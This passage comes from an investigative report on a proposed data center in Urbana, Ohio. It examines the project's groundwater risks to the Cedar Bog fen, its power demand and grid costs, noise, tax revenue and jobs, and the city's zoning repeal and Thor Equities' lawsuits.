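The claim is plausible for a sealed system in a building with a small staff, but it would be impossible for a large building with evaporative cooling. Engineers can run a closed loop past the servers and still cool that loop with an evaporative tower outside, so the phrase "closed-loop" does not by itself guarantee low water use. A promise of a specific number of gallons is more useful, provided that someone can enforce it. Oracle has committed to a ceiling of 60,000 gallons a day for office use in New Mexico. O'Grady offered Urbana a comparison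 at a public meeting, not a limit in a permit or contract.

It is also unclear whether the figure includes the water needed to fill a closed loop and top it up. Oracle (2026) later acknowledged that a closed loop needs a first filling. If O'Grady meant one building of 460,000 square feet, the 2-million-square-foot campus in Thor's later settlement offer would use about 15,700 gallons a day at the same rate, the same amount as 52 homes.

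### Five routes of harm

**Pumping.** A well lowers the water table around it, and Forsyth listed wells among the things that could dry up the springs. The 12-homes figure works out to 3,600 gallons a day, or 2.5 gallons a minute. According to *Champaign County Ground-Water Resources*, by Dobbels, Sommers and colleagues, wells in the county's outwash can yield up to 300 gallons a minute away from the Mad River and more than 1,000 beside it. A 300-gallon-a-minute well could supply the day's 3,600 gallons in 12 minutes. Steady use of 2.5 gallons a minute, more than a mile away, would almost certainly have no detectable effect on the fen.

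At a million gallons a day, the risk to the fen would be serious enough to need detailed modeling. Regional supply figures would not settle it, because the fen's springs need the water table to reach the surface at one particular slope, and the fen could dry out even if the region had enough water. *Ohio Chamber report says there's enough water for data centers* (Martinez-Smiley, 2026) reported that the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which was arguing for data center tax breaks, had found enough water in the Miami Valley for growth through 2030. The Miami Conservancy District's *State of the Water 2003-2021* (2024) describes levels in the region's main aquifer as stable overall.

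Rain that falls on a roof or a parking lot cannot soak into the ground beneath it and recharge the aquifer. Jones estimates recharge in the county's outwash at 2 to more than 10 inches a year, with the high rates where the soil is sandy and the water table is shallow. At 10 inches, a 460,000-square-foot roof would keep about 2.9 million gallons a year, or 7,900 a day, from reaching the aquifer. At 6 inches, roughly the statewide average, it would keep out 4,700 gallons a day. The roof alone could deprive the aquifer of more water than the building's taps and cooling system would use combined, and O'Grady's figure does not include this loss. A single-story campus of 2 million square feet would block about 34,000 gallons a day at the higher rate, not counting pavement.

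These are still small amounts for an aquifer that Forsyth describes as very extensive, and the loss is avoidable. Urbana gets about 38 inches of rain a year, most of which evaporates, runs off or returns to the air through plants. The roof would shed about 11 million gallons a year. The aquifer might receive more water than it does from the fields now if the developer sent that runoff to basins where it could soak into the gravel, but it would receive none if drains carried the runoff to a stream.

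**Warm or salty runoff.** Soaking more runoff into the ground can also put more pollution there. Summer rain heats up on roofs and asphalt, and winter rain washes road salt off pavement. Warm water would probably cool as it traveled a mile or more through gravel. Salt is more worrying because it dissolves in the groundwater and moves with it, and gravel removes little of it. Clean roof water could safely go into the ground if the developer kept it separate from runoff from roads and parking lots.

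Runoff could also reach the fen quickly over the surface if the site drains into Cedar Run, the stream that flows through the preserve. The existing farmland can also pollute the water, since fertilizer is one source of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the Miami Conservancy District lists as problems in the Mad River basin. The district also lists the spread of pavement and roofs among the causes of unhealthy streams.

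Deliberate discharges from a data center are a separate matter. In July 2026 the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency dropped a plan to ease the rules for these discharges (Thorsberg, *Ohio Scraps Controversial Plan to Ease Data Center Wastewater Discharges*, 2026; WVXU, *What an Ohio EPA decision on data center wastewater discharge means*, 2026). The decision does not establish where wastewater from the Urbana data center would go. The 12-homes figure does not address discharges either, because it measures how much water enters the building, not the condition of what leaves the site.

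**Coolant and fuel spills.** Closed-loop cooling uses less water but keeps a large volume of treated liquid on the site. WYSU's *Columbus City Council considers data center regulations, including water usage requirements* (2026) describes a proposal to make data centers report additives such as biocides and corrosion inhibitors in the water they send to sewers. Similar chemicals could reach the soil if an outdoor pipe failed. Data centers also usually store diesel for backup generators. Diesel tends to cling to soil, whereas many coolant additives dissolve and travel with the water.

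Double-walled tanks, leak alarms and paved containment areas make a serious spill unlikely, but any that escaped would move easily through the gravel. A rough calculation can assume that the gravel transmits 2,000 gallons a day per square foot, the threshold of Jones's highest class, that the water table falls 15 feet per mile and that a quarter of the gravel's volume is open space. Groundwater would then move about 3 feet a day and take about seven years to travel 1.5 miles. A cleanup crew would have time to act if monitoring wells near the building detected the leak. If the only monitoring was at the fen, the pollution would already have spread through much of the aquifer in between by the time it was detected.

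**Construction dewatering.** Builders who dig below the water table have to pump the hole dry. In a state observation well in Urbana, the water level has ranged from 12.4 to 24.8 feet below the surface, according to Dobbels and colleagues, though the depth at the site could be different. Shallow foundations for a single-story building might stay above the water table, but deep utility trenches or tanks might not. One pump removing 100 gallons a minute would remove 144,000 gallons in a day, as much as the finished building would use in 40 days. The effect would be temporary, and a builder could return clean water to the ground nearby. O'Grady's figure is for daily operation and does not include construction.

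### The missing study

Experts interviewed in *What we do and don't know about the environmental impact of data centers* (Swartsell, 2026) said that data centers do not always threaten the environment and that the risk depends largely on the project and its location. Assessing the Urbana proposal therefore requires a study of its site. Johnson and Page had both wanted one, but as of early December 2026 there was no sign of a published hydrological study of the Thor site and its connection to the fen. Jones warns that his county map cannot replace a site investigation, and Forsyth's contours show the general flow around the fen but not the effects of a building.

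When a proposed highway bypass threatened Cedar Bog in the early 1970s, a consulting firm set a local precedent by studying the road's likely effects on the fen for the Ohio Department of Transportation. A regional groundwater investigation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a nonprofit but less than a thousandth of Thor's proposed investment. Jones suggested in 1995 that communities might require developers in sensitive areas to show how they would protect groundwater.

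An adequate study would need to measure at least the following:

- The height of the water table at several wells between the site and the springs, through at least one full year, to establish where water from each part of the site goes.
- The soil and gravel under the site, including any clay layer that would slow a spill, and how readily the gravel transmits water.
- The flow, temperature, acidity and salt content of the springs before construction.
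- The share of the springs' water that comes from the site, from the rest of the outwash and from deeper rock.

The developer would also have to disclose the source of the building's water, its peak daily water use, the drainage plan, the depth of excavation, and the type and quantity of stored chemicals. Measurements at the springs would have to come first because the springs' flow and temperature vary naturally. Without several seasons of earlier readings, neither side could show whether a later change came from the data center or the weather.

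## Electricity, noise, taxes and jobs

Neither Thor nor CyrusOne published how much electricity the Urbana data center would need. The best evidence comes from AES Ohio, the site's electric utility. In mid-2025 it told PJM, the regional grid operator, that a customer wanted service near its Urbana substation, with 150 MW by October 2026 and 300 MW by June 2030. PJM's *Dayton Supplemental Projects* (2025) lists the request without naming the customer. PJM posted it on June 27, 2025, nearly eight months before residents saw a plan.

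### The power request

The request was probably for Thor's site. AES Ohio's *Large Load Adjustment 2025* (2025) includes it in a forecast of data center demand, and the companies say they began evaluating the land in mid-2025. CyrusOne also says it has an agreement with AES Ohio to serve the campus. However, Thor owned no land in Urbana until August 2025, and Baxtel gives 2028 as the project's planned year, two years after the customer wanted its first 150 MW. Highland or another prospective developer may have made the request before Thor arrived.

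Two rough comparisons support the figure of 150 MW for the first building:

- Thor's similarly priced plan for Kingston, Georgia, is for 150 MW.
- A data center planned for Trenton, in southwestern Ohio, would use 250 MW in four buildings of 220,000 square feet each, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026). At the same power per square foot, Thor's 460,000 square feet would need about 130 MW.

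One building seems likely to need between 100 and 200 MW, though neither comparison is precise because demand depends heavily on the servers a tenant installs. At Trenton's density, the 2-million-square-foot campus in Thor's later settlement offer would need about 570 MW, nearly twice the full request near the Urbana substation.

AES Ohio assumes that its large new customers will use 85% of their peak demand on average. For a 150 MW building, that is an average of about 128 MW. A typical American home averages about 1.2 kW, so the roughly 4,400 homes needed to house Urbana's population would use about 5 MW. The building would use about 24 times as much.

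### Who pays for the grid

A customer this large can raise other people's bills in two ways. The more visible one is construction, since the utility may have to build substations and lines. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents residential utility customers, notes in its *Quick Facts* that customers have historically shared such costs.

The cost depends greatly on the location. PJM's *Dayton Supplemental Projects* (2026) gives AES Ohio's estimates for two other data centers:

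| Data center site | Demand | Grid work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipp City | 300 MW | A new substation on an existing 138-kilovolt line, with short connections | $25.8 million |
| Marysville | 800 MW | Two new substations and two five-mile lines, with a connection to the 765-kilovolt network | $246 million |

Tipp City is the closer match for Urbana. In both places, the customer asked for 300 MW and the nearby lines are 138 kilovolts or less. CyrusOne says it chose the site because the grid already has spare transmission capacity, which would lower the cost further. If the work cost about $26 million, it would be under 3% of the planned investment, which the developer could easily afford. Divided equally among AES Ohio's more than 500,000 customers, that would be about $50 each before financing costs, but a project like Marysville's would be nearly $500 each.

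Thor promised that the "end-user will pay for all necessary grid and transmission upgrades," Oladimeji reported. CyrusOne went further and said the data center would not increase residential and commercial bills. Paying for upgrades would cover most of the construction cost, although the promise would need to include work at distant substations as well as the connection itself. It would also need to apply after construction, because if AES Ohio built for 300 MW and the customer left or used only 100 MW, other customers could end up paying for unneeded equipment.

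Data centers can also affect the price of electricity itself. PJM pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand, and the price it pays rises when demand grows faster than supply. Customers across the region then pay more, whoever paid for the data center's substation. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel says growing demand from data centers can push up residential prices, and reports that many Ohio consumers saw supply prices rise by 10% to 35% in June 2025. Data centers were probably not the only cause.

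CyrusOne cites research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, which found that large new users tend to lower rates by sharing the grid's fixed costs. That could well be true of the local wires if they have spare capacity, but it is much less reassuring about supply, where new demand can raise the price for everyone. One 150 MW building would add only about 0.1% to PJM's peak demand, so its own effect on prices would be small. But AES Ohio's September 2025 list had eight large requests totaling 6,335 MW, and their combined effect could be much larger.

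This also limits what Urbana can gain by keeping data centers out. The city can avoid the cost of a local substation, but its residents will still pay regional power prices. According to the City of Springfield, a data center there by the developer 5C, less than 15 miles from Urbana, has a load of up to 150 MW.

### No tariff to enforce the promise

Ohio has a tariff, a utility's set of approved prices and terms, written for data centers, but it does not cover Urbana. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, the state regulator, ordered AEP Ohio, which is not Urbana's utility, to create special terms for data centers (PUCO, 2025). Commissioner Dennis Deters emphasized that the order applied only in AEP Ohio's territory, Utility Dive reported.

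AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* is an example of an enforceable version of the promise. A data center must pay each month for at least 85% of its highest demand in the previous 11 months, or for a set share of the capacity it reserved if that is greater. A data center whose demand fell from 150 MW to 60 MW would still pay for at least 127.5 MW. Some customers must also provide a guarantee or collateral equal to half of their minimum charges for the whole contract, so the utility could recover money if they abandoned it.

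Those terms did not fully address supply prices. In August 2026 the commission ordered AEP Ohio to take further measures to protect other customers from data centers' effects on energy prices, according to PUCO (2026). The second order is good evidence that paying for grid upgrades is not enough to support a promise about customers' total bills.

AES Ohio may get similar terms. In May 2026 the commission's staff recommended separate rate classes for data centers in the utility's pending rate case. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PUCO Staff Backs AES Tariff Before Proof Exists* (2026) called this "ratemaking by speculation" and pointed out that staff had acknowledged less data center activity in AES Ohio's territory than in AEP Ohio's. Many requests never become buildings, as the association says, but a utility needs a contract before it builds, so waiting for the problem to appear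 would largely defeat the purpose. No decision had been reported as of early December 2026.

Without a tariff, the promise to Urbana depends on CyrusOne's agreement with AES Ohio, whose terms are not public. An individual contract can protect other customers. AES Ohio said it designed its agreement with Amazon to shield other customers from costs, which it estimated at $22.8 million in the first phase of a project that could reach 1,500 MW. The state's consumer advocate still asked federal regulators to make sure that households would not pay, according to Utility Dive. AES Ohio had filed that agreement, so regulators and the advocate could examine it, while Urbana's residents had only a statement on a company's website.

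### Noise and generators

Besides the school across the road, the site's neighbors include people who would find it hard to escape constant noise. The Vancrest nursing home has 126 residents, 16 of them medically fragile, and about 100 staff, according to the Springfield News-Sun. Sharlon Conrad, its assisted living director, said the state health department heavily regulates the inside of the building and asked, "what about the outside?" Vancrest had joined the annexation petition in 2024, according to the City of Urbana, but that did not mean it agreed to a data center next door. Connie Flanly of the nearby Olde Towne Condominiums said the project would "practically ruin the south part of Urbana."

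Most data center noise comes from cooling fans and backup generators. The Kansas Department of Commerce's *DC Mythbuster* (2026), which defends data centers against common criticisms, puts typical noise inside a server hall at 70 to 95 decibels, and staff there usually wear hearing protection. The walls would block most of that noise, so the outdoor equipment matters more to neighbors. Ohio Cooperative Living's *The cloud next door* lists a steady hum among the biggest complaints from people who live near large data centers, but also says many of these centers are quiet.

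Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so equipment that measures 70 decibels at 100 feet would measure about 52 at 800 feet. Sound from a long row of fans fades more slowly, and low-pitched sound passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound. A campus with four times as much equipment as the first building could be 6 decibels louder, so neighbors would learn little about the full campus from a noise study of that building alone.

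CyrusOne promised low-noise fans, enclosures around the cooling equipment and generators, and heavy-duty exhaust silencers. It also offered setbacks, with sound barriers "where needed", and said acoustic consultants would predict noise levels at the property line before construction. The company gave no maximum in decibels. It promised to comply with local noise regulations, but published accounts of the dispute cite no numerical limit in Urbana's code. The council listed noise among the subjects to study during the moratorium, which suggests members lacked confidence in the existing rules. Thor told WYSO in June that opponents had made "wildly exaggerated claims" about noise, but it gave no figure either.

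The generators would burn diesel, and CyrusOne compares them to the ones at hospitals and schools. That is fair for a single engine but misleading for the whole site, because full backup for a 150 MW building would take 50 generators if each supplied 3 MW, a common size for a data center.

CyrusOne says the generators would run only in emergencies and for minimal testing, but does not give the hours. It also says its agreement with AES Ohio will help keep power reliable "during times of grid scarcity," without explaining how. A data center can help a strained grid by switching to its own generators, as Springfield's could in a grid emergency. If CyrusOne plans to do the same, many of the engines could run together for hours during a heat wave, close to a nursing home. An enforceable limit on testing times and total running hours would have answered more of the neighbors' concerns than a list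 of equipment.

### The tax agreement that did not exist

Urbana had almost certainly not given Thor a tax break, although several accounts say it already had. WYSO reported in its chronology that the council approved a Community Reinvestment Area (CRA) agreement with the company in November 2025, and Peak of Ohio also listed an agreement among the city's approvals.

Under Ohio's CRA program, a city first draws an area's boundaries. A company that wants to build there can then negotiate an agreement that exempts part of the new building's value from property tax for a set number of years. The owner still pays tax on the land. Urbana's council took only the first step, by a 5–2 vote on November 4, 2025. Before the vote, Feinstein told members that they were creating an area, that no agreement was under consideration, and that the council would make the final decision on any future agreement.

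The city repeated in February that it had no such agreement with the developer. By then it had a reason to say so, but Feinstein gave the same explanation before the public dispute began. Urbana City Schools (2026) also reported in April that, according to city staff, negotiations had not started. There was therefore no percentage, term, school payment or job commitment to evaluate.

Urbana does use these agreements. In May 2025 the council unanimously approved an amended one with the truck maker International Motors, and a separate agreement to compensate the schools, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council meets in regular session*. Thor may have expected to negotiate something similar later. It also had a reason to wait, because asking for a tax break would have given the council leverage it lacked over the building itself.

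### What the city might have collected

Thor projected more than $3 million a year in revenue for the city and $2.8 million for the schools. The city's share would equal about 34% of its projected 2026 budget of $8.8 million. According to Peak of Ohio, the company based these figures on its own analysis of the expected investment, property values and current tax rates. Thor did not publish the calculation or say whether it assumed a tax break. The school district said it knew nothing about the revenue beyond the developer's information sheet. It also told voters that the project had no effect on its current need for a 1% income tax, which was on the ballot that May.

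Trenton's agreement, which its council approved in July 2026, allows a rough check. It exempts 75% of the value of the new buildings from tax for 15 years. Trenton's finance director valued the buildings at $265 per square foot, or $233 million in total. The abatement reduces their taxable value to about $58 million, and the land brings the taxable total to close to $68 million. The schools would receive $824,000 a year during the agreement and $3 million a year afterward, while the city would receive $513,000 and then $1.87 million. Together, these amounts equal about 2% of the taxable value each year.

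On the same basis, Thor's 460,000-square-foot building would be worth about $122 million. That is far below the $1 billion investment. Much of that money would go into servers and other equipment, and Ohio no longer taxes ordinary business equipment as property. The table adds the $8.5 million Thor paid for the land and applies Trenton's 2%. The last column starts from Thor's projection and assumes that the projection included no abatement. Both columns hold property values constant.

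| Share of building value excused from tax | Annual revenue at Trenton's valuation | Annual revenue based on Thor's projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.6 million | $5.8 million |
| 50% | $1.4 million | $3.0 million |
| 75% | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |

Over 15 years, a 75% abatement would cost the city and schools about $27 million at Trenton's valuation, or $63 million if Thor's projection is right. The higher figure assumes that Thor's $5.8 million is the tax before the abatement, which is fairly safe. If it were the tax left after the abatement, the building alone would have to be worth more than $1 billion at a 2% tax rate.

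Thor's total is more than twice the estimate from Trenton, even when that estimate assumes no abatement. Urbana's tax rates could be higher, or an assessor might count more of the cooling and electrical systems as part of the building. Thor's division of the money is also odd, because it gives the city slightly more than half of the combined revenue, while Trenton's schools get 62%. With Trenton's division, Urbana's city government would collect about $1 million a year without an abatement, or 11% of its budget, and $300,000 with a 75% abatement, or about 3%. Either amount would be useful to a small city, but both are far below 34%.

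Defenders of abatements usually argue that the alternative is no revenue at all. Trenton's mayor, Ryan Perry, told a resident that the business would not come without one. When Yellow Springs, a village south of Urbana, considered a CRA for rental housing, Council Vice President Gavin DeVore Leonard asked whether people preferred certain revenue in 15 years or a continued lack of revenue, according to the Yellow Springs News (2025). The argument is weaker for Urbana because Thor bought land and submitted a site plan without an abatement agreement, so it either did not need one or was confident of getting one.

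### Jobs

Thor projected more than 1,000 temporary construction jobs over several years and 30 to 80 permanent ones. CyrusOne promises only "hundreds" of construction jobs on its page and gives no permanent total. Thor's permanent figure looks realistic, since Trenton's developer, Prologis, expects 120 jobs in 880,000 square feet, or about 63 in a building the size of Thor's. Even 80 permanent jobs would be a small number for a $1 billion project, at one for every $12.5 million. At Trenton's valuation, a 75% abatement in Urbana would cost between $23,000 and $61,000 a year for each permanent job.

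The new workers would add little to the city's revenue. If 80 people earned $75,000 each, the average in Trenton's agreement, a 2% city income tax would bring in $120,000 a year. Taxing construction workers' wages could bring in considerably more, but only for a few years.

The Trenton case also shows what a city can gain by negotiating. Prologis first offered an annual payroll of $5 million and raised it to about $9 million after city leaders and residents complained. It agreed to pay $1 million up front to the school district and a career center, and had already paid about $2.7 million toward water and sewer service. Urbana never reached that stage, and Thor's job numbers remained projections with no penalty for missing them.

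### House Bill 646

State legislators considered rules in 2026 that would have addressed both the tax break and the electric bills. House Bill 646 began as a proposal for a study commission but had become much broader by June. The new version would have limited local tax abatements for data centers to 50%, according to WYSU (2026). WCPO's *Ohio lawmakers take up sweeping data center regulations bill* (2026) reported that the bill also would have created a separate electric rate class and required utilities to file a data center tariff with the state commission. AES Ohio would then have needed a tariff regardless of the outcome of its rate case.

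Manufacturers opposed the separate rate class. John Seryak, an energy engineer for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, agreed that customers should pay the costs they create but warned that the bill's minimum charges could be unworkable, according to the association's *Rushed HB 646 is 'Opposite of Customer Protection'*. The association also feared that a special rule for data centers would make it easier to single out other industries later.

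On June 10 the Ohio Senate sent the bill back to its Energy Committee after negotiations broke down over the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* reports that the exemption had cost over $1.4 billion more than the state estimated in 2025. Amazon, Meta and Google already have contracts that protect their exemptions into the 2050s. In the Ohio Senate's *Smith Statement on Delayed Data Center Legislation* (2026), Senator Kent Smith, a Democrat, blamed the Republican majority for failing to end the exemption.

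WYSU reported at the time that substantive action was unlikely before November. As of early December, there was no report that the bill had passed, and it will expire when the legislative session ends at the end of the month. A narrower proposal, House Bill 706, would impose minimum requirements on data center customers. The House referred it to committee in February 2026, and FastDemocracy's *Impose certain minimum requirements on data center customers* (2026) lists no later action.

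## The rejected site plan and the repeal of the zoning

While state legislators were still arguing over House Bill 646, Urbana used its ordinary zoning procedures to close the site to Thor. City staff refused to process Thor's site plan because they considered it incomplete, and the Board of Zoning Appeals (BZA), which hears appeals of staff zoning decisions, agreed. In June 2026 the council removed data centers from the permitted uses in the M-1 district. The repeal was the more serious obstacle, because Thor could have corrected its application and waited out the moratorium.

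### The February application

Choice One Engineering submitted the site plan for Thor on Friday, February 13. According to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana BZA denies appeal on proposed data center site plan*, city officials say a representative of the firm told them that day that the application was not ready and that the firm had filed it because the applicant's lawyers wanted it filed.

Thor probably hurried because the council was due to take up a moratorium on February 17. By filing on February 13, it could say it had applied while data centers were still a permitted use and no moratorium was in force. Whether that date gave Thor a vested right became an issue in its lawsuits. The council dropped the moratorium from its February 17 agenda and did not adopt it until March 3. That gave the lawyers 18 days after the filing, more than they could have foreseen, but Peak of Ohio mentions no corrected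 application in that time.

City staff decided they could not accept or process the application. They had probably reached that view by February 26, when the City of Urbana wrote that it had not received "a completed site plan, or any other documents reflecting the developer's plan". The claim about a completed site plan was defensible, but the claim about other documents was misleading, because staff had received an application for a data center 13 days earlier, even if they thought it incomplete, and the council had discussed details of the building on February 17. A resident who read the notice could easily have concluded that Thor had filed nothing.

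Peak of Ohio does not list what was missing, so the plan may have lacked a few drawings or most of its content. Staff also said the project might need approval as a major subdivision instead of as a site plan. A subdivision divides land into lots, and in Ohio a major one usually involves new streets or more than five lots. Thor's proposed loop road between the two highways may have prompted the staff's concern. If they were right, Thor would have had to start again with a different application, even if it filled the gaps in the site plan.

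### The appeal

Staff rejected Thor's plan in February, and no board had considered it when the council adopted the moratorium. The appeals board had no case until Thor appealed on March 20, more than two weeks later. WYSO's chronology incorrectly says that Thor submitted the plan to the appeals board in February and that the board rejected it shortly afterward.

Thor Equities brought the appeal with Urbana Investment Group and Highland Real Estate, the developer in the 2024 pre-annexation agreement. Highland was therefore still involved after Thor arrived. The applicants argued that the staff's decision was improper and asked the board to send the application to the Planning Commission, which acts on site plans under the city code.

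A win for the applicants would only have started the commission's review, and the moratorium would still have held up the project until March 2027. They probably cared most about the application's date, because a ruling that staff should have accepted it on February 13 would have helped them argue that it came before both the moratorium and any change to the zoning.

The hearing probably took place in April. At the start, the applicants' attorney asked to postpone it until May 11. He said his clients had not received proper notice and needed more time to prepare, and that the board was not at full membership. He argued that these problems threatened his clients' right to due process. City officials answered that they had mailed notices to the property owners listed on the county auditor's website and published notice in local newspapers. Several neighbors at the hearing confirmed that they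 had received theirs. The board unanimously refused the postponement.

The neighbors' confirmation shows that the city sent notices, though not that Thor received one. But Thor's affiliates owned about 133 acres at the site and should have been on the auditor's list. The applicants also brought the appeal themselves, so they knew a hearing was coming. Their request for more time was more reasonable, because the moratorium was already in force and a delay until May 11 would have done the city little harm. Refusing it gave Thor a procedural complaint to take to court. Peak of Ohio reports no separate answer from the city about the board's membership. The vacancy probably did not decide the outcome, since the vote was unanimous.

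The rest of the hearing was long and resembled a trial, with lawyers for both sides presenting evidence, arguments and studies. Residents also commented. Officials repeatedly said that the board was deciding only whether the application was complete, so possible harm to Cedar Bog and possible revenue for the schools were irrelevant. The board unanimously upheld the staff's decision.

The board was probably right on that narrow question, since it is hard to call the application complete if Thor's own engineers said on the day of filing that it was not ready. But this account comes from city officials, who opposed Thor in the case, and Peak of Ohio does not report whether Choice One confirmed it. In his statement after the decision, Raj Vohra of Thor did not defend the application but repeated that the project would bring in millions of dollars a year for schools, police, fire services and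 infrastructure.

The ruling did not prevent Thor from trying again with a complete plan. Once the moratorium ended, the Planning Commission would have had to judge that plan under a code that still allowed data centers and that only the council could change.

### Eight weeks to a repeal

The repeal began on April 21, when the council unanimously passed a motion that was not on its agenda. The motion directed Feinstein to draft the documents for referring the change to the Planning Commission. Peak of Ohio could not get comments from other council members that night because they were in a closed session. This was an awkward start because residents had accused the council of secrecy, even though many of those residents wanted the repeal. The later steps were announced in advance and included a public hearing.

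Councilwoman Amy Jumper introduced the resulting resolution at the next meeting, which WYSO dates to Monday, May 4, though the council had scheduled it for Tuesday, May 5. Accounts of the vote conflict. WYSO reported that the resolution passed 4–2, which would mean that two members opposed a process the council had unanimously started two weeks earlier. WYSO did not name them or give their reasons.

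The 4–2 count is probably from that night's vote to buy the former White's Ford property for the public works department for $3 million. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana Council approves public works purchase, advances data center zoning rollback* reports 4–2 for the purchase and gives no count for the zoning resolution. GatherGov's *Development News for Urbana, Ohio*, an automated summary of the meeting, puts the zoning vote at 6–0.

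GatherGov's summary is not a reliable source by itself, and it gets the resolution's number wrong. But a 6–0 vote fits the unanimous votes before and after, and the property purchase was more likely than the repeal to divide the council. The purchase was not in the original 2026 budget, and GatherGov reports that members and residents raised concerns about its cost and the lack of public discussion. Probably nobody voted against the repeal in May, so its supporters had no dissenters to win over by June.

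In April 2025, all seven council members voted to allow data centers, but by March 2026 only Audra Bean opposed the moratorium. The council's votes in April and June were unanimous, so she must have either supported the repeal or been absent.

According to GatherGov, many council members said in May that they felt uneducated about data centers and wanted to return to the original zoning while they did more research. That is hard to reconcile with the city's statement in a February notice that the council had received "clear information" in its meeting packets before the 2025 votes. The members' wish to restore the original zoning first also helps explain why they did not wait for their own study committee. With data centers removed from the zoning, the council could study them without worrying about when the moratorium would end.

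On Monday, May 18, the Planning Commission voted 7–0 to recommend repealing the 2025 zoning. City officials declined to comment, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana Planning Commission recommends removing data center zoning changes*. The next evening, the council passed an emergency motion to speed up its review, though city procedure still required three readings and a public hearing, according to Peak of Ohio's *Citizens urge “fixing the record,” Urbana City Council discuss data center zoning*. Residents at that meeting were still complaining about how the city had handled the project, and one, Brad Winner Sr., urged officials to "fix the record."

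The council gave the repeal ordinance its first reading on June 2. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana Council advances zoning repeal, cybersecurity plan; approves airport funding requests* numbers it 4634-26, but the site's report of the final vote numbers it 4635-26. The council gave first readings to two ordinances that evening, so the earlier report may have mixed up their numbers. Thor bought its last tract of land on June 5.

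The council held the public hearing and second reading on June 9 at a fire station. Representatives of Cedar Bog spoke, and residents raised concerns about pollution, traffic, water use and noise. Some worried about sound at particular frequencies as well as overall volume, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana residents voice opposition to proposed data center at public hearing*.

On June 16, the council unanimously passed Ordinance 4635-26 before one of its largest crowds in recent years. Peak of Ohio reported that residents applauded, cheered and hugged. The three readings had taken two weeks, compared with three weeks for the 2025 amendment.

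### A pause and a repeal

Ordinance 4635-26 returned the zoning code's chapter on manufacturing districts to its wording before Ordinance 4621-25. This removed data centers from the permitted uses. It probably also restored the stricter rules on building height and land use intensity that the 2025 ordinance had relaxed, so the repeal could affect ordinary factories too.

Other parts of the 2025 package appear to have survived. Thor's land is still inside the city and in the M-1 district, where Thor can propose any use that remains on the list. The definition of "computing infrastructure providers" came from a separate ordinance that amended a different chapter, so it may still be in Urbana's code even though the city no longer permits those businesses.

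The moratorium had only paused new projects and did not change the list of permitted uses. Cities usually present such pauses as time to study and write rules. City of Middleburg Heights' *Ordinance No. 2026-42* (2026), which the mayor of that Cleveland suburb introduced, cites the need to review state codes and is written to stop the city from accepting data center applications for up to 12 months. A ban on filing can prevent developers from rushing in applications during a pause, but it would not have stopped Thor, which filed before Urbana's pause began.

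Unlike a moratorium, a repeal does not expire, so Thor could no longer simply wait for March 2027. Data centers would return to the list only if the council passed a new ordinance, following a Planning Commission review, a public hearing and three readings.

Thor could not get around the council by returning to the BZA. The board can sometimes grant a variance, which is permission to depart from a zoning rule, but under the code section in American Legal Publishing's *Supplementary Conditions and Safeguards*, it cannot grant an appeal or variance for a use that the district does not permit. The Zoning Inspector, who must issue a permit before anyone builds, also has to follow the code, apart from a few exceptions that American Legal Publishing lists. One is a planned unit development, a district with rules written for a particular project. Thor could conceivably have tried that route, but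 it also requires the council's approval.

The repeal was an ordinance, so a later council could reverse it. Opponents who wanted something harder to undo had to take the question to voters.

It is also unclear how far an Ohio city can go in excluding an industry. WYSO described the repeal as making data centers "banned in the city". The ordinance apparently did this by omission, since the code does not permit uses it does not list. Findlay, another Ohio city, tells residents in its *Proposed Data Center Zoning Ordinance* that state law does not allow a "blanket denial of a specific business type" and that cities must use reasonable zoning standards. Findlay was explaining its own choice to regulate data centers, so its statement is not a ruling on Urbana's code. Urbana can also argue that it restored an older list of uses rather than writing a new prohibition against one industry, but that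 defense is less convincing because it made the change in response to one project.

The repeal clearly applies to new data center applications. It is less clear whether it applies to the one Thor filed four months earlier, which the city had never accepted as complete. Thor took the dispute to federal court three days after the vote. Peak of Ohio reported that the company sued the city, its council and the appeals board.

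## Thor's lawsuits and the settlement offer

Thor already had a case against Urbana in county court when it sued the city in federal court on June 19, 2026. The county case is an administrative appeal, most likely of the Board of Zoning Appeals' ruling that the February site plan was incomplete. The federal case also covers the moratorium. Both depend heavily on whether a company that files before the rules change can hold a city to the old rules, even if the city considers the filing incomplete. In October the Ohio Supreme Court ruled for the village of Lordstown in a similar dispute. That decision weakens Thor's position under state law but does not settle the federal claims.

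### The county appeal

Peak of Ohio reports that Thor filed the appeal in Champaign County Common Pleas Court earlier in 2026 to challenge the city's handling of the project. Ohio generally allows 30 days to appeal a local board's decision, so if the board ruled in April, Thor probably filed in April or May.

A common pleas judge in this kind of case works mostly from the record of the board's hearing. The judge decides whether the board's decision was illegal, arbitrary, unreasonable or unsupported by enough evidence, and can uphold it, reverse it or send it back with instructions. Higher courts have much less room to revisit the facts. Court News Ohio's *Appeals Court Exceeded Its Authority in Portage County Surface Mining Case* describes a dispute over a 225-acre property in Streetsboro, almost the size of Thor's site. The city's planning commission refused a permit for sand and gravel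 mining there shortly after the city stopped allowing surface mining. The common pleas court allowed the mining, and a divided Ohio Supreme Court later held that an appeals court had been wrong to reweigh the evidence.

A landowner can therefore win in common pleas court even after a city has changed its rules. But Thor's appeal looks harder, because Streetsboro's commission had ruled on a permit, while Urbana's board only agreed with staff that there was no complete application to rule on.

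Even a complete victory for Thor in county court would probably only send its application to the Planning Commission, but the case could strongly affect the federal lawsuit. If the county court rules that the application was incomplete and that ruling becomes final, the federal judge would ordinarily have to accept that finding.

### The federal complaint

Thor filed the second case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio. According to Peak of Ohio, Thor alleges that Urbana improperly denied its application and then adopted the moratorium because of public opposition. Thor argues that these actions, and the way the city handled the company's appeal, violated the city charter, the zoning code, Ohio law and constitutional protections. Peak of Ohio does not specify the constitutional claims.

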